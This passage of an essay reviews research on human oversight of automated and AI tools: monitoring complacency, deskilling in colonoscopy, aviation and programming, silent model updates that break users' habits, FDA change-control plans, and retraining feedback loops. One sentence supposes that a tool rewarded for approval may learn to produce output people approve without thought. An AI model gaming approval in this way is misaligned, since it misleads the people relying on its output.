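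Short periods of automation may do little harm to people's manual performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people perform three flight tasks manually for ten minutes, let the computer do one of them for ten minutes, and then take it back. People reported at most half of the small irregularities in the automated task, and only a quarter when that task was fuel management. Yet their performance was not significantly worse when they resumed manual control. However, each group had only six people, and a pilot or plant operator may watch an automated system for much longer than ten minutes.

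Researchers compare studies like these using the *degree of automation*, a ranking of how much of a task the machine does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates the ranking with alarms. A general alarm indicates only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the particular problem ranks higher, and a system that also recommends a response ranks higher still.

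Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and their colleagues proposed that a higher degree of automation helps while the machine works but does more harm when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* recounts how they tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of 18 existing experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

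The meta-analysis measured how consistently each outcome rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but with worse performance after it failed (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). Workload also tended to fall, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefits were clearer than the costs, which were most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action.

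### What happened with professional crews

Few of those 18 experiments involved professionals doing realistic work. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted that the results applied there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether the existing data were suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) examined an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Under the lumberjack effect, awareness should fall as automation increases, but the crews' awareness rose. The researchers also did not find the expected effects on workload or on how well crews handled a failure. They concluded that designers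 should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews follow test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised system kept working. There is little reason to expect a working aid for handling faults to make crews worse at handling them. A proper test would have required the aid to stop working or give bad advice.

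Their objection to the measure of awareness is also persuasive. The crews rated how important various plant readings were, which partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had only eight crews, so the experiment could have missed a real effect, and it did not measure routine performance. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which the lumberjack effect predicts.

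In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson defended a broader view of failure, pointing out that automation often fails because something it depends on has failed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a faulty sensor set off an automatic function at the wrong time. This is a good criticism of laboratory studies, in which the automation usually fails for no reason that participants could discover. But even on this broader view, the nuclear experiment didn't involve an automation failure if, as Wickens and colleagues describe it, the aid kept working properly when the valve stuck.

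So the nuclear study does not refute the lumberjack effect, but the laboratory studies don't establish how large the effect is among professionals. Professionals may do better because they know their equipment and can learn when it is likely to fail. In most experiments the failures come at random, so participants can't learn this. But most experiments include several failures in one session, and people get better at detecting failures after the first. An operator at work may wait years for a first failure, so the experiments could underestimate the danger.

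Earlier studies of ordinary drivers also had mixed results, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not. Findings on mental workload also differed between studies.

### Can people learn to keep checking?

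Some researchers conclude that nobody can remove the tendency to stop checking a mostly reliable machine. They think designers therefore have to work around it, for instance by giving the operator a real part of the task instead of having her only watch.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Warnings therefore seem like weak protection. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, requires judges to receive a list of warnings about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, before they rely on its scores. Adding a second person to watch the machine may not help much either, because people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort.

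But "cannot" is stronger than the evidence supports. Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once, so training them to divide their attention might reduce it, though there is little evidence yet on whether it does. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This result concerned bias rather than complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey cautioned that it was not conclusive, but it suggests that people can check more carefully when they have a reason to.

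The second half of the claim, that designers should work around the tendency, has stronger support. In the experiments, people checked the machine better when watching it was their only task, when its reliability varied, or when they had to answer for the result. An employer or designer can change these features of the job or the machine without having to change the person. Deliberately making a good machine less reliable would be a strange remedy, though, and Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often.

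Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to the field's standard solutions, including training, procedures and design, and argue that each can worsen the problem it was supposed to solve. Bainbridge still saw value in training. Even if it can't make operators keep checking, it can prepare them to take over. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

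## Does relying on a tool erode the skill needed to overrule it?

An operator who keeps checking a machine can still fail to overrule it if she no longer knows what a right answer looks like. Bainbridge expected this to happen to plant operators who had stopped controlling the process by hand. Losing the ability to do a task unaided after handing it to a tool is usually called *deskilling*. People also use the word for two other problems, which need different evidence and probably different remedies.

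Some programs help doctors find small growths in the bowel. A doctor who could once find these growths by eye may lose that skill after years of using such a program, and a trainee who has always used one may never acquire it. Either of them may also come to look mainly for what the program marks, without noticing the change. Her eyesight and knowledge may be as good as ever, but she won't overrule the program because she now judges what is important by what it marks.

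### How to measure the loss

People's results with a tool are weak evidence of whether they are losing the skill needed to overrule it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of research on AI and learning, separates what people produce with a tool from what they can do without it. If K₀ is someone's unaided capability at the start and K₁ is their unaided capability after a period of using the tool, the change is ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

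Capability also changes for other reasons, such as experience, and test scores change when the cases get harder. To isolate the effect of the tool, a researcher needs similar people who did not use it:

effect of the tool = ΔK of users − ΔK of non-users

If the researcher assigns the tool at random, both groups should start out about equal, so comparing their scores at the end is enough. Most studies of working professionals, including the two best-known studies of doctors, lack a group of non-users.

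### Nineteen Polish endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, looking in particular for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In late 2021, four Polish centres installed a program that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the program in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average, found adenomas in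 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a very serious one.

This is ΔK for users, and there is no figure for non-users to subtract, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no withdrawal times, meaning how long each doctor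 spent drawing the camera back out and inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patient groups probably still affect the result.

This doubt is strengthened by the results with the program switched on. In the later period, those examinations found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent that the doctors had earlier found without it. Part of the drop could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which is a simpler explanation than the doctors having become so much worse that the program could not make up for it.

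Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, so the drop, if real, may not be a loss of skill. That seems more likely than forgetting, because these doctors had decades of practice and still did 47 per cent of their later examinations without the program. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination also hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though these are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest decline.

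### Three years in a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for much longer. One Japanese centre put a detection program in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. From examinations between January 2021 and December 2023, the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the program to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the program arrived kept improving in examinations without it. Those with lower rates neither improved nor declined.

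Three years of records make it hard to believe that such programs always cause a steep decline. But this study also has no comparison group of non-users, so the better doctors might have improved just as much, or more, without the program. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in *Endoscopy*, the journal that published the study, called the result reassuring but noted that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the program. The study also left out examinations by novices, who have the most to learn.

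In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, Henry and East (2026) raised a different worry about the same data. Doctors had found more of the serious growths when the program was off. Henry and East suggested that the program draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

The Okumura group's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts. Doctors found 72 high-grade adenomas with the program and 79 without it, and 16 invasive cancers with it and 31 without. The published percentages make the difference in high-grade adenomas look larger, at 3.0 against 4.6 per cent. But 79 out of 2,356 patients is 3.4 per cent, so the 4.6 is probably a share of the growths found. On that measure, a program that finds many extra small growths will look worse even if doctors miss nothing serious.

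The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. If each cancer belonged to a different patient, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 31 about 4 times in 100. The Okumura group attributes the difference to unmeasured differences between the patients. This seems the better explanation, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and even a distracted doctor would probably see them, but only a study that randomly assigned patients could settle the question.

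Henry and East's comparison concerns what the program does while it is on, so it is not evidence of deskilling. But it does cast doubt on the adenoma detection rate, the measure both colonoscopy studies use, because a doctor could maintain her rate by finding small growths while getting worse at finding the ones that matter.

### Which flying skills fade

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than endoscopists have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use, from letting it fly the aircraft to flying by hand from basic instrument readings. The researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

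*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots' hand-eye skill in controlling the aircraft held up fairly well, but that they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is worrying if pilots are relied on to overrule an autopilot, because they can't notice that it is heading the wrong way unless they know where the aircraft is and where it should be going.

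A simulator test like this measures only pilots' current skill, so it can't show how well the same pilots navigated ten years earlier. Flying without a map is also harder for everyone, so some of the errors may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a loss of skill. Still, the uneven result suggests that a check of hand-flying alone could pass a pilot who has lost track of the navigation.

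### Learning with the answers supplied

The evidence about people who are still learning is stronger, because researchers can assign the tool at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code), some with an AI assistant and some without. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for over a year, according to a summary by Anthropic, a company that sells AI coding assistants. They built two features with the library and then took a quiz they knew was coming.

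The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67 per cent, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is a skill programmers need when they have to reject an assistant's faulty code. The experiment covers only one short task and one quiz, so it shows that the AI group learned less that day but doesn't show whether they would have caught up with more practice.

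People can also fail to develop a skill when they use a program that only makes predictions. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, had people solve a series of logic puzzles. Some had a program's predictions for the first half, then lost them without warning. These people had not developed the skill that others had built up by working alone. The more blindly they had trusted the predictions, the more their performance fell.

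Help from AI does not always have this effect. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, where those given an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern among their programmers. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the pattern may arise because keener learners ask for more explanations.

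A trial by Bastani and colleagues, also in Fan's review, avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the type of help. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary AI tutor, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but those students then did 17 per cent worse than the no-AI group in an exam without the tutor. The hints version raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable loss in the exam. So whether people learn depends partly on how much thinking the tool leaves to them, which the designer has some control over.

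### Taking on the tool's standards

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) connect these losses to the philosophical idea of *domain-specific autonomy*, a person's ability to govern her own decisions within a particular field of skill, such as diagnosing patients. It requires that she is competent in the field and that the values guiding her decisions are really her own.

One argument about competence is that most AI tools give users no sign when they fail. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during an MRI scan knows that the image will be unreliable, but a wrong answer from an AI tool may look just like a right one. The user therefore can't tell when to stop relying on the tool and think for herself, and feeling certain is no longer a reliable sign that she is right. Over time she also gets less practice and loses confidence in her own judgement, so she becomes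 less willing to reject the tool's advice when she should.

They accept that some lost skills don't matter. Few people mind that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and their serious errors are easy to spot. The argument applies to tools that fail more often and less visibly.

The part about values assumes that a person can judge whether a new priority fits who she is only if she can notice that she has acquired it. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased program. They made errors that matched its bias, and kept making more errors than other people after the program was gone. In another experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an assistant that was slanted for or against it, and their opinions afterwards leaned the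 same way. Only 10 per cent noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it contradicted that view.

These experiments show that a tool can influence people after they stop using it, but they don't confirm Buijsman and colleagues' hypothesis that a doctor's values drift over years of use. Professionals also absorb many standards from teachers and colleagues without noticing, and we still regard those standards as their own. But a hospital's many teachers disagree with one another, whereas one program may push every doctor in the same direction.

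Better failure warnings would not solve this problem, because it can arise when nothing has failed. Even if a detection program marks every small growth correctly, a doctor who works with it every day might come to think that finding small growths is the point of the examination.

### Practice without the tool

The obvious remedy is to have people do the task unaided from time to time. Buijsman and colleagues recommend this for high-risk work and compare it to the regular training that pilots must do. They know of no empirical results on whether unaided practice helps people whose tool gives no sign when it fails.

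The colonoscopy studies accidentally come close to testing whether unaided practice preserves skill, because the doctors in both kept doing many examinations without the program. Detection in those examinations held up in Japan but fell within months in Poland. If the drop in Poland was real, doing almost half of the work unaided was not enough to prevent it. Neither study compared doctors with different amounts of unaided practice, so neither can show how much is needed. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with the tool and a period without it.

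The pilot study suggests that hand-flying practice should include navigating without the map display, because navigation skills fade while hand-flying skills last. The equivalent for programmers may be to practise finding faults in code rather than writing more of it.

Practising on real patients also puts some of them at risk. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used a detection program and 36.7 per cent when they did not. At those rates, a doctor who switched the program off for 100 examinations would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. The risk may be lower in some places, since a trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant benefit from a detection program. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations without putting any patient at risk, but someone would first have to test whether that keeps up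 their skill in real examinations.

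## What happens to human control when the tool is updated or changes itself?

An operator can lose control of a tool when the tool changes, even if she remains as skilled as before. Suppose a nurse has learned over a year that her ward's alert program is dependable for elderly patients but often wrong about patients who have just had surgery. She acts at once on its advice about elderly patients and examines the surgical patients herself. If the vendor installs a new version overnight, what she learned about the old one may no longer apply.

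How often this happens depends on the kind of tool. A *locked tool* behaves in a fixed way until its maker releases a new version. A *learning tool* changes with data gathered in use. Its maker may retrain it at intervals or let software update it automatically, which engineers call *continuous learning*. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) mentions a cancer centre that updated its models for predicting prostate cancer outcomes once a year. A yearly update at least produces a distinct version that somebody can examine before doctors rely on it. With continuous learning, the tool may differ from one week to the next, and two hospitals that bought the same product may end up with different ones. If the tool learns from its operators' responses, it can also learn their mistakes. If it causes harm that nobody could foresee,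 this may open the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

Locking every tool would not solve the problem, because patients and treatments would still change. Some tools also need correcting. Ötles and colleagues cite a model that tens of thousands of American clinicians used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's maker updated it after reports that it performed poorly.

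### What the operator knows about the tool

An operator uses her *mental model* of a tool, her understanding of what it does, when it is right and when it fails, to decide when to check it. Without one, she would have to check everything, which would defeat much of the tool's purpose, or guess which answers to check. Her control therefore depends on knowledge that an update can make false without her noticing.

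*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these new mistakes, so she may act on them.

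Some invented numbers show how much damage this can do. An office handles 1,000 cases, 700 of type A and 300 of type B. The old tool gets all the type A cases right but only 100 of the type B cases. The operator has learned this, so she accepts its answers on type A and checks every type B case herself, getting 95 per cent of them right. Together they get 700 + 285 = 985 cases right.

The new tool is right on 640 cases of type A and 220 of type B, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent. But if the operator keeps her old habits, she and the tool together get 640 + 285 = 925 cases right, and wrong decisions rise from 15 to 75. The tool improved on type B, where she was already ignoring its answers, and its new errors are on type A, where she relies on it.

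Even an operator who discovers the problem may not be able to recover the loss. If she checked every case and was right on 95 per cent of both types, she would get 950 right in total. She would be checking more than three times as many cases as before, with a worse result. To do better, she would need to recognise which type A cases the new tool gets wrong, and they may have nothing obvious in common.

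### Measuring the break

*Update compatibility* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the invented office, the old tool was right on 800 cases. If the new one is still right on every type B case the old one got right, both are right on 640 + 100 = 740, and compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues took the idea of compatibility from software engineering, where an update is "backward compatible" if older programs that depend on the software still work. Here, a person's habits depend on the old version, as those programs do.

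The researchers built a game to test whether incompatible updates harm people's decisions. Paid online workers judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. A player could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose to compute the answer, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin began at 80 per cent accuracy, so a player who always accepted would on average earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so nobody could get better at the task itself.

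Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players the update was compatible: Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, so they could still trust it wherever they had learned to. For others, it started to fail on objects it had previously got right. Players with the compatible update did better than before. Those with the incompatible update did worse than players whose Marvin was never updated, even though accepting every recommendation would now have earned them about 1 cent a round. Their results partly recovered as they learned the new pattern of errors, then levelled off.

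The game probably understates how long relearning takes at work, because players saw the result of every decision immediately and had a simple rule to find. The doctor in the readmission example may have to wait a month to learn whether a patient comes back. But her medical knowledge might help her notice an absurd recommendation, whereas the game was deliberately designed so that players couldn't use prior knowledge to do this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a more accurate tool can make a team perform worse, but not of how much worse a hospital would perform.

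### Do people notice a silent update?

Players in the Marvin game could at least see their earnings drop. Many operators get no such signal, and the maker may not tell them that the tool has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can detect such unannounced updates themselves.

In one study, 252 people recruited online looked for matches for portraits of American Civil War soldiers. Each person did eight searches, and each search used a Microsoft face-recognition model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random. The 2021 model returned about 20 results on average, and the 2017 model returned 378. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search, while the screen showed the number of results from both.

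Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Mohanty and colleagues report that people recognised change better than continuity, at 57 against 38 per cent. But when the model had stayed the same, participants said it had changed 62 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when it really had. They seem to have tended to answer "different" in general, with no real ability to tell.

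Most searches also used a new portrait, which made the comparison harder because a short list of results could be due to the photograph. An operator who sees hundreds of similar cases might do better, but nobody asks her after each one whether the tool has changed.

The silent change didn't harm these participants. With the newer model they found 62.6 per cent of the true matches in their search results, compared with 56.1 per cent with the older one, and a similar share of the matches they picked was correct. The difference in matches found was statistically significant, so the paper's summary understates the result by describing it as no measurable improvement. The measure also leaves out the benefit of retrieving more true matches, because it counts only those the software had already retrieved. This is compatible with the Marvin result, because an update does that kind of harm by breaking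 a habit, and people who used two models in random order over eight searches had no time to form one.

People notice some changes, but these may not be the important ones. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had online workers make a series of decisions with an AI system that explained its recommendations. Partway through, the explanations changed while the recommendations stayed the same for everyone. Some participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about, and others judged whether borrowers would default on loans, which they know somewhat more about.

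Participants in both experiments noticed that the explanations had changed, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that they followed the advice more or less often. The trust that participants expressed did change, but only where they had some knowledge of the subject, and it rose or fell with how well the new explanations fitted what they already believed. An operator's feeling that a new version is better is therefore poor evidence that it is, since she may only be reacting to explanations that fit her beliefs better.

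### Retraining without losing old successes

Developers could avoid some of the damage by training the new version to keep the old one's successes. Ordinary training does not do this because it minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as the program gives a lower probability to the right answer, and the loss is calculated without using the old version.

Bansal and colleagues trained one program on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The replacements performed better, but with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, their compatibility was only 72, 66 and 40 per cent. The lowest figure is less alarming than it looks. If two versions are each right on 80 per cent of cases, they must both be right on at least 60 per cent, so compatibility can't fall below 75 per cent. A score of 40 per cent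 is possible only if at least one version was far less accurate than that, and few operators would have built firm habits around a program trained on 200 examples. Still, the results show that better performance doesn't guarantee compatibility.

Their remedy adds a term to the loss:

total loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss. D is the penalty for new errors, which equals L on cases the old version got right and zero otherwise. The developer chooses the weight λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while at λ = 2 a mistake on a case the old version got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on any other case. Bansal and colleagues also tried penalising any departure from the old version's predictions, but that worked less well because it pushed the new version towards the older, less accurate one.

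As the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, and the program became noticeably worse only at high values. Average accuracy may also hide harm to some groups. If the old tool served one group of people badly, it had few successes with them, so the penalty protects few of their cases, and setting λ high could mainly preserve good service for those who already had it.

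The score has a more basic weakness as a measure of human control. Suppose the invented office had a choice between two updates.

| Per 1,000 cases (invented numbers) | Old tool | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on type A | 700 | 640 | 700 |
| Right on type B | 100 | 220 | 160 |
| Accuracy of the tool | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| Old successes kept | – | 740 of 800 | 740 of 800 |
| Right together, with the operator's old habits | 985 | 925 | 985 |

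Update 2 loses 60 of the old successes on type B and gains 120 new ones there. It has the same accuracy and compatibility as Update 1, but Update 1 causes 60 more wrong decisions while Update 2 causes none, because the operator was already checking type B. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* if it makes no new errors on cases where a particular user trusts the tool. They recommend limiting new errors everywhere, because a developer with thousands of users can't easily track what each of them trusts. An update with no new errors is safe for every user's habits, but one with a compatibility score of 92.5 per cent may not be.

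Many medical tools need a different measure because they give each patient a risk score and the hospital or doctor decides what counts as high, so two surgeons may use different cutoffs. Ötles and colleagues show that the ordinary compatibility score for the same pair of programs can then be 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on where someone sets the new cutoff.

Their alternative, *rank-based compatibility*, uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome (such as dying in hospital) and the other did not. A program ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome. The measure is the share of the old version's correctly ranked pairs that the new version also ranks correctly. In a small example with 11 patients, the old version ranks 26 of the 30 pairs correctly. The new one ranks 28 correctly but gets one of the original 26 wrong, so its compatibility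 is 25/26.

When Ötles and colleagues added this measure to the training loss for a model predicting deaths in intensive care, rank-based compatibility rose by 0.019 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), and the model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients did not fall significantly. This is a small gain, equal to about 19 more patient pairs kept in the correct order for every 1,000 that the old model ranked correctly. The measurements come from stored hospital records, so they don't show whether doctors would make fewer mistakes with the more compatible model.

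### Notices and staged releases

Telling people about the change seems to be the simplest remedy. Design guidelines recommend it, but a notice that only announces a new version may not help much. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits, after it added the newer face-recognition model. The users knew the model was new but got no details, and they recorded their impressions for two weeks.

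They invented conflicting explanations. Some thought the old model paid more attention to hats, and one speculated that the new model could read writing in the pictures. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. People may also expect too much of a new version. Wang and Yin cite research in which novices assumed that an AI system would correct its own errors over time. In the invented office, a notice that accuracy had risen from 80 to 86 per cent would be true, but it would give the operator no reason to start checking type A.

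A useful notice would show her where the new errors are, but Bansal and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Developers may release updates too often for busy experts to retrain each time, an update may change the tool's behaviour in many unrelated places, and it is often impossible to summarise these changes in terms a person can use. The tool could instead help her by showing a confidence figure with each answer, but these figures are often inaccurate.

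The photo website also kept the old model and let users switch between the two. Across 100 photographs, users preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both for 19. One user found that the old model ranked second a face that the new one did not show at all. Operators cannot see that an update has lost a success like this if the old version is gone. Running both versions would be harder in a busy ward, but software could compare them in the background and flag only the cases where their results differ.

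In a *staged release*, the maker gives the new version to a few users or sites first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. How well this protects operators depends on what someone measures at the first sites. If the office in the example logged only the tool's own errors, the release would look like a success. If it counted errors in the final decisions instead, it would expect to find about 15 in 200 cases with the new version and 3 with the old one. A small trial would be enough to show the difference, but someone would have to establish the right answers independently. Operators at the first sites may also check more carefully than usual because they know the version is new, which would hide the problem until the wider release.

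### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face a related problem, because a tool that keeps changing may no longer be the one they approved. In the United States, makers of medical devices must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that wants to retrain its tool often could have to apply repeatedly. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* instead. The maker describes future changes when it first applies and, once the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying each time.

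The latest FDA guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a legal summary by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

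The December 2024 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* covers changes made by people and changes the software makes itself. It recommends that makers set acceptance criteria in advance and test each change on data the program has never seen, generally from different sites than the training data. According to Healthcare Dive, makers should also say whether a change will be the same everywhere or tailored to particular hospitals or patients. This matters to a nurse who works at two hospitals, because she may be able to trust the same product at only one of them.

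The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A maker that departs from its plan can generally no longer sell the device lawfully across state lines. If a competitor later seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has such a plan, it must use the version from before any planned changes. This stops a series of small changes from lowering the standard for the next device.

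The 2024 text relies on labelling to inform users. The maker should state on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the maker should update the label where appropriate to describe what changed, how the device now performs, and how users will learn about the change, for example through new instructions or a version history. The photo website's users received much less information than this. But a nurse with access to a version history can still use the device out of habit as they did before the update.

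Whether a plan protects the operator's control depends on its acceptance criteria. If the maker of the invented office's tool had promised only that each new version would be at least as accurate as the last, Update 1 would have passed. A limit on new errors in type A would have stopped it, but to set that limit, the maker would have had to know that operators rely on the tool there. The maker could not learn this from a label or a test on stored data.

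A plan's validation methods could fairly easily include a test of the operator. The maker could give people who have used the old version for months a set of cases to handle with the new one, including some that only the old version got right. It would then count how many of the new errors they accept, with and without a notice. In the office, an operator with her old habits would accept all 60 new errors. If she still accepted 50 after reading the notice, the maker would know that the notice had failed. The Marvin game was a test of this kind, with strangers and a made-up task.

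Operators could not repeat such a test every time a continuously learning tool adjusts itself. The maker would have to collect changes and test them in batches before release, or allow automatic changes only for cases that operators always check themselves. In the office, the second option would mean letting the tool learn freely on type B while keeping it fixed on type A.

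## What happens when the tool learns from the people who check it?

A tool that keeps learning can go wrong even on cases that the operator always checks, because it learns partly from her decisions. A maker *retrains* a tool by fitting it again to newer records, which reflect what people did after seeing the old version's advice. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a hopeful version of this, called a "Learning Machine", in which doctors plan treatment with the tool's help, the hospital records how each patient fares, and regular updates keep the tool safe and make it more effective.

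A *feedback loop* forms when a tool's output changes the data it later learns from. If a tool warns that a patient will get sicker and treatment prevents it, the data may make the warning look wrong. A prediction that would otherwise have been wrong can also cause the outcome it predicted. And if a tool's maker rewards it for winning people's approval, it may learn to produce output that people approve without much thought.

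### When treatment hides the risk

Suppose an alert program flags 200 hospital patients. Without early treatment, 80 of them (40 per cent) would deteriorate. The nurses treat all 200 and prevent 60 of these cases, so the hospital's records show that only 20 of the 200 (10 per cent) deteriorated. The maker then retrains the program on these records and sets it to flag patients whose predicted risk is at least 15 per cent. The new version estimates the risk for similar patients at 10 per cent and no longer flags them. If the nurses rely on the alerts, they stop treating such patients early, and 80 in every 200 deteriorate.

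Neither the old program nor the nurses had made a mistake. But a false alarm and a prevented emergency look the same in the records, because in both cases the program flagged a patient who then stayed well.

If the maker retrained the program again after the nurses had stopped treating these patients early, the recorded risk would return to 40 per cent, the warnings might come back, and the cycle could start again. Combining old and new records would slow the decline in estimated risk. If every period had the same number of patients, the average risk across one untreated period and one treated period would be 25 per cent, falling below 15 per cent after six treated periods. A program that took treatment into account could in principle learn that 10 per cent is the risk *with* treatment. But if the nurses treat every flagged patient, the newer records contain no similar untreated patients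 for comparison.

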